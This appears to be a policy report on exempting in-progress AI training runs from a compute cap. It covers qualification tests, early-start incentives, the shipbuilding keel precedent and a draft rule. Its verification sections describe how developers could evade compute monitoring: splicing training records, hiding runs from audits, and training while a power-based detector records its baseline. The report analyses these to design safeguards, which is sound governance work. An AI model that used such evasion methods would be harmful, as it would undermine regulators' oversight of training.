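The US Clean Air Act's test falls between the 5% test and Avco. Amendments in 1977 required a new type of permit for large polluting plants in areas with clean air if construction commenced after 7 August 1977. Construction has "commenced" only if the owner holds all the air-pollution permits needed before construction. The owner must also have either begun a continuous program of building on the site or signed contracts that it cannot cancel or modify "without substantial loss".

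That last condition is a better test of reliance than the amount of money committed, because it concerns what the owner would lose by stopping. Run C's developer owes $5.6 billion for chips, but it can use them to serve customers or train a smaller model, so it would lose little by cancelling the run and should not qualify by contract. It might still qualify through the other route, because it has begun a continuous program of training. The Act sets no minimum amount of construction, so a drafter who borrowed this definition would need to add one.

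### Whether the law requires compensation

Under the US Constitution, the government must pay when it takes private property for public use. If a regulation only reduces the property's value, courts usually apply the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978). They consider the economic impact on the owner, how much the rule interferes with the expectations behind the investment, and the character of the government's action.

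Run A's developer would probably lose such a case, because it keeps its chips, data and code, it can train smaller models, and the rule applies to everyone. The court briefly rejected a similar claim by Avco, noting that the land still had value. An order to delete the checkpoint would be easier to challenge, because it destroys something the developer owns. But courts have sometimes allowed governments to destroy property without compensation to prevent harm. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia order to cut down cedar trees that were spreading disease to nearby apple orchards. The owners got no compensation for the value of the standing trees.

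EU law protects legitimate expectations, but a company normally needs precise and unconditional assurances from the authorities. It can't simply expect the rules to stay the same, particularly if a prudent business would have seen the change coming. In the 1990 *Sofrimport* case, the assurance came from a regulation that required the European Commission to take account of goods in transit. The Commission nevertheless suspended imports of Chilean apples while one company's shipment was at sea. The EU's top court annulled the suspension for goods in transit and awarded damages. A developer could have a similar claim if a cap's rules required regulators to consider runs in progress, but probably wouldn't if the rules didn't mention them.

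So neither system is likely to force a government to compensate Run A's developer. A legislature could still pay the developer out of fairness or to make the cap easier to pass.

### Matching the test to the aim

Requiring a low, fixed amount of compute already spent is the best way to exclude runs started only to qualify. This test doesn't depend on the developer's plan, and an inspector can check it against the chips. The right threshold depends on how much a run gains by passing. Meeting a threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs $14 million, which many companies would pay to be allowed to finish a model at four times the cap. Meeting one of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million and takes three days at the pace of the examples, which would be a more sensible price for permission to run a cooldown.

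A share test makes sense for a government that mainly wants to avoid abandoning nearly finished models, provided the declared plan becomes a binding limit. The amount of training left is a useful second check, because a run that is 90% complete may still need more computation than Run D does if its plan is large enough.

If the aim is to be fair to investors, the test should measure the financial losses the developer can't avoid, and the result should set a payment instead of a FLOP allowance. Chip contracts should add little to that measure if the developer can use the chips for something else.

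None of these tests limits danger, because they all measure what a run has already done. A regulator concerned with danger should set the same limit on total compute for every qualifying run. With a ceiling of 2×10^27 FLOP, for instance, Run A could finish its 12-day cooldown and Run D could complete its reinforcement learning. But Run B could double the size of its final model, which is a reason to set a lower ceiling for runs that can still finish properly under the cap.

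## The incentive to start large runs early in order to qualify

If developers are allowed to finish any run that reaches a certain point before a certain date, they have a reason to hurry. A company with no run under way might start one just to qualify, and the allowance would then lead to a model that nobody would otherwise have trained. How often this happens depends on the requirements for qualifying and how much warning developers get.

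In the examples below, the government announces a cap of 10^27 FLOP that takes effect 90 days later. The cutoff date is the cap date, and any run that passes the test may finish. Like Runs A, B and C, each run is planned to use 4×10^27 FLOP over 120 days and cost $5.6 billion.

### What an early start costs

Let q be the chance that a run will pass the test and that the government will then keep its promise. V is what the developer gains by being allowed to finish, after paying for the rest of the training, and C is the cost of meeting the test early. Starting early pays if

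q × V > C

V could be very large. If training methods improve threefold a year, models trained within the cap would take about 15 months to catch up with the finished model. By comparison, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of the next.

Most of C is chip time taken from other work. Developers often have to pay for their chips however they use them, and in that case the cost of starting early is the value of the work they postpone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic entered into compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them extending years into the future. Six days of training cost $280 million at $2 per chip-hour, but a company whose chips earn $5 an hour from customers would give up about $700 million.

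An early run also uses older methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that developers can put a better algorithm straight into their next pretraining run, so a company that starts 90 days early misses any improvements made in that time. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, 90 days of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.3. A developer starting 90 days later could therefore match the model from a 4×10^27 FLOP run with about 3.05×10^27 FLOP, which would cost $1.3 billion less. This saving is probably an upper limit, because a developer can still adopt some improvements partway through a run, particularly in the data and in post-training.

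More recent publications give similar rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The 90-day factor would then be 1.28 (1.15 to 1.58). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold progress a year, which would make the 90-day factor 1.19 to 1.56. But these figures and the threefold rate all seem to come from a single 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023, so they don't confirm one another, and none of them measures progress in 2026. At the sixtyfold yearly rate that Barnett cites as the top of the range, the factor would be 2.7.

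A single yearly rate of efficiency gains may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested the main innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, these innovations could account for less than a hundredfold gain, because some of the most important improvements help large runs far more than small ones. A frontier developer may therefore lose more than a university by starting early.

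Even so, having to use older methods does little to deter an early start. The early run uses four times as much compute as the cap allows. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer would have to start about 15 months early to lose that advantage. If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, it would take almost 17 months. The sixtyfold rate shortens the period to about four months, but a run started 90 days early would still come out ahead of one that kept to the cap.

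Poor preparation might deter developers more. In Erben and colleagues' timetable, design and small experiments begin weeks or months before training. A company that starts training on the day of the announcement has to skip much of this work unless it was already nearly ready. If haste raises the chance of having to throw away the first 30 days of training by ten percentage points, the added expected loss is $140 million. A developer in a hurry may also skip safety work.

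### Which tests deter an early start

The next table considers only chip costs and leaves out older methods and poor preparation. It shows how much the finished model would have to be worth, beyond the profit from a lawful model, for an early start to pay.

| Test | Training needed | Chip cost of passing | Worth needed at a 50% chance of qualifying | Worth needed at a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
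| Started before the cap date | One hour | $1.9 million | $5.6 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 5% of planned compute | 6 days | $280 million | $5.9 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 25% of planned compute | 30 days | $1.4 billion | $7 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 50% of planned compute | 60 days | $2.8 billion | $8.4 billion | $5.9 billion |
| 75% of planned compute | 90 days | $4.2 billion | $9.8 billion | $6.1 billion |

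A stricter test adds surprisingly little if the developer is confident of qualifying. The computation that the test requires is computation the developer needs for the model anyway, so the money is lost only if the run fails to qualify. With K as the full cost of the run and W as the worth of the finished model in the sense used in the table, the condition becomes

W > K + C × (1 − q)/q

When q is 1, the last term disappears and the test adds no cost. A developer that fails the test may also be able to salvage a smaller, lawful model, which would further reduce the expected cost of starting early.

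A different weakness of a start-date rule is that a developer can qualify with only an hour of training. That hour costs $1.9 million and gives the developer the option to train above the cap, without having to decide yet whether the model is worth $5.6 billion. Almost any company with enough chips would buy that option, so we should expect every serious developer to make at least one token start.

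Developers might start runs even before a cap is announced. Suppose a developer values permission to finish at $1 billion and thinks it has a 50% chance of qualifying if a cap comes. Spending $1.9 million on a token start is worthwhile if the chance of a cap is more than about 0.4%. Under a 25% spent-compute test, with permission worth $5 billion, starting early would be worthwhile only if the chance of a cap were above 56%. A spent-compute test therefore discourages developers from starting runs because of rumors, but discourages them much less once a cap is certain.

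### How notice weakens a spent-compute test

A run started on the first day of a 90-day notice period reaches 75% of its planned compute by the cap date. It would easily pass a test that requires 25% or 50% of planned compute to be complete, although its developer may have started it only because of the announcement.

| Notice | FLOP a new run can reach by the cap date | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|
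| None | 0 | 0 |
| 7 days | 2.3×10^26 | 6% |
| 30 days | 10^27 | 25% |
| 90 days | 3×10^27 | 75% |
| 120 days | 4×10^27 | 100% |

A share test can exclude runs that began after the announcement only if the required share is greater than the notice period divided by the length of the run. With 90 days' notice and a 120-day run, the required share must be more than 75%. Such a test would also exclude Run A, which would have completed only 40% of its plan, even if the notice was shorter than 48 days and Run A had therefore begun before the cap was announced.

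A higher percentage doesn't help against a developer with more chips. If the developer can double its cluster, the same plan takes 60 days, so it can finish the model a month before the cap date and wouldn't need a completion allowance.

Advance notice of a cap encourages developers to start runs early, even if the law makes no exception for runs already in progress. Training is unrestricted until the cap date, so a developer could start at once, train for 90 days including a cooldown, and legally finish a model of 3×10^27 FLOP. An exception for runs in progress strengthens this incentive. Moving the cutoff date for the exception back to the announcement or earlier would prevent new runs from qualifying, but developers could still train until the cap date.

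Developers will usually get some informal notice as well, because a bill goes through committees and a treaty has to be negotiated and ratified. The wait between the signing of SALT I and its entry into force was longer than any of the example runs.

### Why chips limit some rushes and not others

A cluster of 970,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 3×10^27 FLOP in 90 days. That is enough to bring fifteen runs to 5% of their planned compute, three runs to 25%, or one run to 50% with some capacity left over. Under a start-date rule, the cluster's owner could start one nominal run an hour, or more than 2,000 over the same period.

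A company might well want five or ten unfinished models, though none would want 2,000. It could start several designs, wait to see which looked best, and finish only those. It might also sell the others if the law let a buyer keep the right to finish them. Under a start-date rule, a company could acquire a practically unlimited number of these rights, whereas under a 25% test it would have to use 10^27 FLOP for each one.

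The industry's growing supply of chips loosens this limit. Broadcom's shipments in one quarter of 2026 would be enough for two more clusters of this size. Qualifying a run also takes much less time than finishing it. The owner that brought fifteen runs to 5% would need another four years and eight months to complete them on the same cluster, so it would hold exempt runs for years unless the allowance expired.

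A spent-compute test may also cause more training before the cap. If the cluster's owner had planned to serve customers until the cap date, a start-date rule would let it spend one hour on a nominal start and then go back to serving them, but a 25% test would require it to train for the whole 90 days to qualify three runs. That makes the test worse for a government worried about what developers might create in the last months before the cap.

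However, the start-date rule mostly postpones the training. Each run started just to qualify could later become a model of 4×10^27 FLOP, and little limits the number of such runs. A spent-compute test is probably still the better choice for a government that cares about how many models end up above the cap, especially if it gives little notice. At 30 days' notice, the cluster could bring only one new run to 25%.

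### Two developers deciding whether to start

A developer also has to consider what its competitors will do. In a hypothetical case, developers X and Y each have enough chips for one run and are sure they can pass the test. A finished model would be worth $10 billion if only one developer had one, but $5 billion to each if both did, because they would compete for the same customers. A developer without a model would lose $3 billion in business if its rival had one. Finishing the run costs $5.6 billion.

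| | Y waits | Y starts early |
|---|---|---|
| X waits | X: 0, Y: 0 | X: −$3 billion, Y: +$4.4 billion |
| X starts early | X: +$4.4 billion, Y: −$3 billion | X: −$600 million, Y: −$600 million |

If Y waits, X gains $4.4 billion by starting. If Y starts, X loses $600 million by starting too, or $3 billion by waiting. X therefore does better by starting in either case, and so does Y. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both start, both end up worse off than if both had waited, and the public gets two models above the cap.

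Developers may still start early even if they are unsure of qualifying. Suppose each has an even, independent chance of qualifying and loses what it spent on meeting the test if it fails. Both still start under a 25% or a 50% test. Under a 75% test, a failed attempt costs $4.2 billion, and starting no longer pays for a developer whose rival will also start. One developer would then probably start while the other held back.

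These payoffs are made up, and different ones would give a different game. If two such models were worth $6 billion each, both developers would profit from starting and would not want to restrain each other. If the allowance covered only a cooldown, a qualifying run would be worth less and might not justify starting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar choice facing a leading country and a lagging one, and finds that a mutual pause becomes easier to sustain as the winner's advantage shrinks. In that model, moderate doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also makes a pause more attractive. Doubt about whether a run will qualify could have a similar effect, although a vague law has other drawbacks.

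Rivalry may matter more than impatience. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three AI companies racing through a period of very rapid progress, which they get through in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. The companies' preference for early profits and their disregard for the danger to others don't explain the whole difference. In the model, the rest comes from the contest for first place. These numbers depend on the paper's assumptions about how companies behave and aren't measurements of a real race.

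A cap date makes it harder for the two developers to agree to wait. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing firms and finds that the threat of racing later can lead them to pause now. That threat depends on being able to resume the race, which a cap prevents. If X starts early and Y waits, Y can't legally retaliate by training a larger model after the cap takes effect. Voluntary restraint is therefore particularly unreliable in the last weeks before a cap, unless the companies can punish each other in some other way.

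### Keels laid before the 2016 pollution limits

Shipbuilders have shown what can happen under a start-date rule. Annex VI of MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, limits the nitrogen oxides that marine engines emit. Its strictest standard, Tier III, applies in the waters around North America to ships constructed on or after 1 January 2016. Older ships are exempt for as long as they sail. A ship's construction date is the date the yard laid its keel, however long the rest of the work takes.

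Yards now assemble most ships from large blocks, so the rules also accept a "similar stage of construction". A ship reaches this stage once the yard has begun work identifiable with that ship and has assembled at least 50 tonnes, or 1% of the estimated mass of its structural material, whichever is less. For any ship with more than 5,000 tonnes of structure, 50 tonnes is the lower figure. A ship with 20,000 tonnes of structure therefore qualifies when 0.25% of it has been assembled. The same share of a 4×10^27 FLOP run would be 10^25 FLOP, or seven hours of training costing $14 million. The required share is smallest for the biggest ships, whereas a compute cap should require a larger share from the biggest runs.

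Avoiding Tier III saved shipowners money. Clarkson Research, in maritimes.gr's *NOx Another Tier Of IMO Emission Regulations* (2015), put the cost of one common exhaust treatment system at about $1.5 million for a medium-sized tanker and up to $4 million for a very large one. It noted numerous reports during 2015 of owners trying to order ships early enough to have the keels laid before the deadline.

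Chinese and Japanese shipbuilders placed up to 200 orders with their own yards before the end of 2015, intending to sell the ships later without the extra equipment, according to a 2016 report in the shipping newspaper TradeWinds. Delegates to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that oversees the convention, later told TradeWinds they thought yards might have laid out as many as 10,000 pieces of metal as potential keels, many of them still unused in 2024. That number is hearsay from unnamed officials, but a ship classification expert explained that it could be high because building and storing a 50-tonne keel was "no cost or effort" for a yard, and entirely legal.

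The best data come from *Assessment of the impacts of the MARPOL Annex VI emission control regulations* (2023), which the United States submitted to the IMO. Of 9,518 ships that entered American ports in 2021, 2,150 had keels laid in 2015, but only eight had keels laid in 2016 and 24 in 2017. The table below combines the paper's counts by year of completion and year of keel laying. The paper doesn't give every combination, so most of the figures are minimums.

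| Year the ship was completed | Ships | Keel from 2015 or earlier | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 585 | 584 | Over 99% |
| 2017 | 532 | At least 529 | 99% |
| 2018 | 366 | At least 330 | 90% |
| 2019 | 490 | At least 347 | 71% |
| 2020 | 410 | At least 242 | 59% |
| 2021 | 271 | At least 92 | 34% |

At least a third of the ships completed in 2021 thus had keels that were at least five years old. Normally the wait is much shorter. About three-quarters or more of the ships completed in 2014 and 2015 had keels from the same year or the year before. The countries TradeWinds quoted told the IMO that yards were still building on 2015 keels in 2022 and later. They also reported something similar in the Baltic and North Seas, where the cutoff came five years later.

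These figures overstate the effect on the world's fleet. Owners had good reason to send ships with old keels to America and use newer ones elsewhere, so old keels are more common among ships in American ports than in the fleet as a whole. The United States suggests another cause, which is that governments decided in 2014 to apply Tier III in future emission zones only to ships built after those zones were adopted. An owner building for routes outside North America therefore no longer needed to prepare for future zones.

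But the second explanation can't easily account for the dates. The ships entering American ports in 2021 had a fairly normal spread of completion years, but their keel dates were strange, with thousands in 2015 and almost none in 2016. If owners had just sent older ships to America, the completion dates would have shifted too. The American paper calls this "evasive behaviour", and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for leaving so many keels in storage.

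Sulphur limits on ships' fuel in the same waters apply to every vessel, whatever its age, so a shipowner can't avoid them by assembling the first 50 tonnes of a ship early. After the limits took effect, fine-particle pollution from heavy ship fuel fell by an average of 79% at American coastal monitoring sites. The sulphur limits are also easier to obey than the engine rule, because changing fuel is simpler than changing an engine.

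Governments have begun to add other dates to the test. For the new North-East Atlantic zone, DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*, a summary from a ship classification society, gives a contract date of 1 January 2027, or a keel date of 1 July 2027 where there is no contract. Any ship delivered from the start of 2031 must comply regardless (DNV, 2026), so storing an early keel until then gains no exemption. The Norwegian Sea has a similar rule, but the Canadian Arctic zone still relies on the keel date alone, according to Clean Shipping International's *DNV HIGHLIGHTS LATEST ECAS FOR NORTHERN OCEANS*.

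### How far the comparison holds for AI

The keel rush shows that ordinary companies will exploit a cheap start-date test on a large scale to save a few million dollars each time. An exempt training run could be worth a thousand times that saving, and a nominal start costs about the same as one exhaust system. AI developers are therefore probably at least as tempted as shipyards were.

However, a stored keel keeps most of its value, while a training run becomes outdated quickly. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold each year, a developer would need less than 1/200 as much after five years. Hoarding runs for years would make sense only if the law let a company redesign the model and keep the original start date. If the rule tied the allowance to a particular architecture and checkpoint, training runs started only to qualify would lose value much faster than keels.

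Shipbuilders also had far longer to prepare. Governments adopted the Tier III limits in 2008, more than seven years before they took effect in North America, and yards could lay keels in many places without attracting much attention. Only a handful of companies can train at the scale of the example runs, so regulators could watch them more easily, though an hour of training inside a large data center is harder to notice than a piece of steel in a shipyard.

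There is no public evidence that an AI company has started a training run early to avoid a rule. But companies haven't had a strong incentive to do so under any rule so far. SB 53 adds duties without forbidding large runs, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Start dates are also mostly secret, so a company could start a run early to avoid a law without outsiders noticing.

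The EU's AI Act gave developers a small incentive to hurry by allowing two extra years to comply for models released before 2 August 2025. OpenAI had known about the deadline for more than a year, yet it released GPT-5 five days after it. Either it couldn't release the model sooner or it didn't think the extra time was worth the trouble. This is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a compute cap, because the Act offered only more time for paperwork and copyright policies, while an exemption for runs already in progress could let a developer train a model that competitors couldn't.

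The best-known changes to training schedules in 2026 were delays. In August, OpenAI said it had slowed its work after the Hugging Face attack and after early tests suggested that its Astra model might reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources towards safety. Neither account mentions a legal deadline.

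*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced Anthropic's delay from November to January and also proposed legislation that would include speed limits and measures to pace the frontier. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Lotz adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, and that calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington.

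If Anthropic had expected a cap that protected runs already under way, it would have had a reason to start in November. It may have thought such a law unlikely, or cared more about security than about qualifying. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post found it suspicious that the six-week wait ends at about the time the new Congress takes its seats, but offered no evidence of a connection. If Congress did pass a cap with a cutoff date of 31 December 2026, a company that had started in November could qualify to finish its run, but Anthropic would not, because it had waited to improve its security.

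## Conditions on permission to finish, and a draft rule applied to four runs

A legislature that lets some runs finish can still remove most of the reasons to start one early by attaching conditions to the permission to finish. Each condition prevents a particular abuse but can fail.

### When the run began

A cutoff date before the announcement is the simplest defense against token starts and other rushed runs, since even a cutoff on the day of the announcement would let anyone who heard the news early start a run in time to qualify.

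It is hard to prove what existed on a past date. Developers had no duty to keep evidence, and a company can edit its own logs. The compute-allocation audits that Larsen and Dean propose would help if they were already in place. Each company would log every job on its chips. For research jobs, the entry would record the owner, the chip type, the chip-hours used, the time window, and the code and datasets. Without such logs, an inspector would have to rely on cloud invoices, electricity records and the dates on saved checkpoints.

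Governments can also agree on a standstill, which bars new large runs while they negotiate. Run A could continue, so its government would still have the reason to stall described in section 5. A standstill on new runs alone is also hard to check. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), the technical tools are not ready, and a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down. Inspectors can confirm much more easily that a data center is powered off than that it is only continuing a run begun before the standstill.

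A long standstill has another drawback. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if governments delay training runs without slowing software research, unused improvements pile up. Developers then make sudden progress when training resumes, or a rival steals the improvements first. If efficiency triples each year, the first runs after a six-month standstill would get about 1.7 times as much from each FLOP.

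### What the developer may do with the run

A frozen plan fixes the model's size, its data and its total FLOP on the day the developer declares them. This stops a company from substituting a better model while keeping the old start date. But too rigid a plan causes trouble, because training seldom goes exactly as expected. For the medium-sized runs their agreement permits, Scher and colleagues sensibly propose that their Technical Body approve a set of small modifications in advance and that the developer report each one when it makes it. For an unfinished run, the set might include lowering the learning rate, removing faulty data and returning to an earlier checkpoint. It would exclude adding parameters or new data.

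A developer that discovers dangerous behavior halfway through a run should be able to train against it. But almost any reinforcement learning could be described as safety training, so an inspector would have to approve each such change individually.

A ban on transfers stops a developer from selling its permission or using it on a different model. The developer might evade the ban with what *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a "glue-ing" attack, presenting segments of different training runs as consecutive parts of one. A company with an hour-old run could attach that run's records to those of an older one. *OVIG* (2026), a method for checking a claimed training run, makes this harder by requiring a single ordered sequence of saved states. Each interval starts from the state that ended the previous one, so a splice has to appear as an interval in which the model changes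 in a way ordinary training can't reproduce.

A completion deadline prevents developers from storing half-trained models for years, as shipyards stored keels. A requirement of continuous progress adds little if the deadline is short. Either condition needs a list of excused delays, like the IRS's, and a limit on total delay, because companies will claim excused delays freely.

### Limiting or pricing the extra compute

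The remaining conditions limit the amount of extra training. With a shared pool, the government sets the total for all qualifying runs, so it knows the maximum in advance, but developers do not know their shares until everyone has claimed. If ten runs the size of Run A divided a pool of 10^27 FLOP equally, each would get 10^26, enough for a cooldown of only about 6%. Handing out the pool in order of application would produce a race to apply, and dividing it in proportion to claims would encourage developers to inflate their claims.

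A charge per FLOP makes developers give up extra training that they don't value much. The AI Futures Project lists taxes among the ways to slow AI development but does not develop the idea. Suppose Run A's finished model would be worth $10 billion, as in the game in section 8. The rest of the training would cost $3.4 billion, leaving the developer $6.6 billion ahead, so only a charge of more than $2.75 billion per 10^27 FLOP, about twice the cost of the chip time, would deter it. Nobody knows the real value, and if the charge is set too low, the developer can just buy an exemption. A charge is even weaker between states, because a government can refund its own developer.

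Deducting the extra FLOP from later quotas looks fairer, since the developer gives up the same amount of compute later. Under a cap on individual models, the regulator could lower the limit on the developer's next runs. But the developer might leave before the deduction applies. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that exceeded its limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. Canada, which was well over its limit, announced its withdrawal in 2011. A company could similarly close and move its staff to a new one, so the deduction also has to apply to any company that has the same owners or takes over the model.

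### Supervising a run that may finish

An inspector watching an exempt run has to confirm that the developer is training only the declared model and following the declared plan. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that checks on training, such as a FLOP limit, are arguably more demanding than confirming that chips run only permitted models. Checks on the first exempt runs would probably rely on inspectors on site. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed include such inspectors, but only three include rerunning declared work.

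The draft by Scher and colleagues is one template for this supervision. If its rules for medium-sized runs applied to Run A, the developer would hand over all its training code, give supervised access to the data and estimate the total FLOP. Inspectors would approve the run in writing, and the Technical Body could request checkpoints and order a pause if it saw worrisome capabilities or behavior. Cameras, power and network measurements, and remote switches on the chips could help the inspectors. If none of this gave enough assurance, the chips would have to be powered off.

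These are strong powers, but the article on training leaves out several things an exempt run would need. It doesn't specify when testing must happen, define "worrisome", or limit how long a pause can last. It also bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of the facility, so a lodged checkpoint would be safest kept there, encrypted under two keys like the sealed checkpoints in section 5.

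Larsen and Dean's proposed audits are a second model, and they cover the rest of the company. An auditor would check how much computing power went to customers, safety work, idle time and making models more capable. The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that it says do not advance capabilities. Projects would be sampled in proportion to their compute, so a secret run that used 10% of that category's compute would have about a 96% chance of being included, though someone would still have to recognize it from the description.

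Two weeks is too slow for an exempt run, because Run A's cooldown takes 12 days and could be over before the first disclosure. Larsen and Dean also argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a fleet the size of Run A's cluster could leave 7×10^26 FLOP unaccounted for in a year, more than the entire Grok 4 run used. Lifland points out that auditors also have to look for chips that aren't in the records they can see. The audits would be good at ruling out a second run hidden on half a company's fleet, but much worse at finding a small one.

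Rerunning samples of the training gives closer control. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, the developer divides the run into short segments, saves the model at the start of each, and publishes a hash that commits it to those files. A random draw then decides which segments the verifier will rerun, so the developer can't know in advance which ones to prepare. The verifier restores the saved state, repeats the training steps, and compares the result's distance from the declared one with how far the model moved during the segment. After the draw, the developer can delete the other files.

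For example, Run A's 12-day cooldown could be divided into 4,000 segments of 10^23 FLOP, each lasting a little over four minutes. Rerunning 40 of them would cost about $5.6 million and need around 9,700 H100-equivalents. The inspector would have a 98.5% chance of drawing at least one faked segment if the developer had faked a tenth of them, but only a 1% chance of drawing a single splice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also mentions tests that need little compute and can be run on every segment, which would be better for catching a splice. The developer would have to store about 23 petabytes of saved states each day until the draw, which is a lot but not out of proportion to such a cluster.

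Deciding where to do the rerunning is harder. A jointly verified data center like the one in section 5 would work, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that mutually trusted computing is hard to achieve. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to rerun because the model's attempts are partly random and may involve outside tools. An inspector could replay the parameter updates from saved attempts, but in the example in section 3 those updates account for only a sixth of Run D's reinforcement learning compute.

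Chips can also be monitored from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured the current drawn by a chip with a coil around its supply cable. A detector that had learned only from idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9% of short recordings of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training was hidden among inference jobs, with a median delay of three seconds. These results are better than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) predicted for power measurements.

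The method would help an inspector check that the rest of a company's fleet isn't training anything, but it can't tell Run A from a forbidden run on the same cluster, since both are training. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 970,000 chips watched separately would produce more than 2.6 million false alarms a day, so the inspector would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. If the developer secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording "normal" work, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault. The inspector therefore has to control that first recording.

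### Tests, stop orders and overruns

An inspector should schedule capability tests by FLOP instead of by date, because a developer with more chips can do more training in a week. The tests need to be close together during a cooldown, when the model improves fastest. Training can continue while the tests run on a copy of the model, unless a result is alarming.

An inspector could use loss to decide when to examine a run more closely. In a proposal quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an inspector should measure loss per character, or set a separate loss threshold for each run and freeze the tokenizer.

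The grounds for stopping a run should be specific enough for a developer to know them in advance. They would include a mismatch between the logs and the chips, an unapproved change, a refusal of access, a breach of security, and a test result above a listed level of dangerous capability. Inspectors also need a way to enforce an order to stop. If all the chips are in one facility, the operator can cut their power from a single point, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as the reliable last resort.

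If a fine is the only penalty for overrunning, it works like a charge per FLOP, because a rich developer can pay it and keep the better model. The inspector can prevent this by making the developer go back to the last lodged checkpoint within the limit, so that the extra training gains it nothing. The developer could hide a copy of the later model, but selling access to it would be risky, since anyone could compare its performance with the lodged version's.

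### A draft rule

The following rule is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It assumes a cap of 10^27 FLOP that takes effect on the day the government announces it.

1. A run qualifies if it had used at least 10^26 FLOP by the cutoff date, 21 days before the cap date, and a document from before the cutoff date shows a plan to exceed 10^27. Pretraining and planned post-training count as one run.
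2. The developer declares one branch of the run, with its parameters, tokenizer, data, code and planned compute. Training above the cap may continue once an inspector has confirmed the declaration. After that, the developer may make only changes that the inspector has approved.
3. The run may use 5×10^26 FLOP beyond the cap, or beyond its total on the cap date if that is higher. Its final total may not exceed its planned compute or 2.5×10^27 FLOP.
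4. The developer may not transfer the allowance to another company, model or branch.
5. Training must end within 75 days of the inspector's confirmation. Hardware failures, official orders and safety pauses extend the deadline by up to 90 days in all.
6. The developer publishes a hash of the training state every 10^23 FLOP and lodges an encrypted checkpoint every 10^26. The inspector reruns 1% of the segments, chosen at random, tests every lodged checkpoint, and may stop the run for up to 14 days on listed grounds. A longer stop needs the agreement of a review panel.
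7. For a year after the run ends, the limit on each new model from the same developer or its owners is 10^27 FLOP minus the extra amount used under clause 3.
8. If the run exceeds its limit, the developer returns to the last lodged checkpoint within it and pays ten times the chip cost of the excess. If the excess is over 2.5×10^25 FLOP, the inspector seals the whole model.

Clause 1 uses 21 days so that any run at the pace of Runs A, B and C either qualifies or can still finish lawfully. A run that narrowly fails the test had used almost 10^26 FLOP by the cutoff date. At that pace it uses another 7×10^26 in 21 days, so it has used at most 8×10^26 by the cap date, which leaves room for a 20% cooldown under the cap. A developer with twice as many chips could fail the test and have used 1.5×10^27 by the cap date, too much to finish lawfully.

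There is no shared pool, because clause 1 already limits the number of runs and clause 3 limits the extra FLOP for each.

### The rule applied to the four runs

Section 1 didn't give Run D's pace. Suppose the run uses 10^25 FLOP a day, so that its pretraining lasted 90 days.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP on the cutoff date | 9×10^26 (day 27) | 0 | 0 | 6.9×10^26 (day 69) |
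| Qualifies | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| FLOP on the cap date | 1.6×10^27 | 5×10^26 | 1.4×10^24 | 9×10^26 |
| Limit on the final total | 2.1×10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 1.5×10^27 |
| FLOP still available | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | Just under 10^27 | 6×10^26 |
| Training time needed | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Chip cost | $700 million | $700 million | $1.4 billion | $840 million |
| Limit on new models for the next year | 5×10^26 | 10^27 | 10^27 | 5×10^26 |

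Run A gets a 12-day cooldown and three days of post-training. Its developer gives up the remaining 1.9×10^27 FLOP of the plan. Assuming threefold yearly progress, the finished model would be about eight months ahead of models others could train at the cap. But under clause 7, the developer's next model would be about seven and a half months behind. A developer with a better design ready might prefer to refuse the allowance, abandon Run A and start a new run of 10^27 FLOP.

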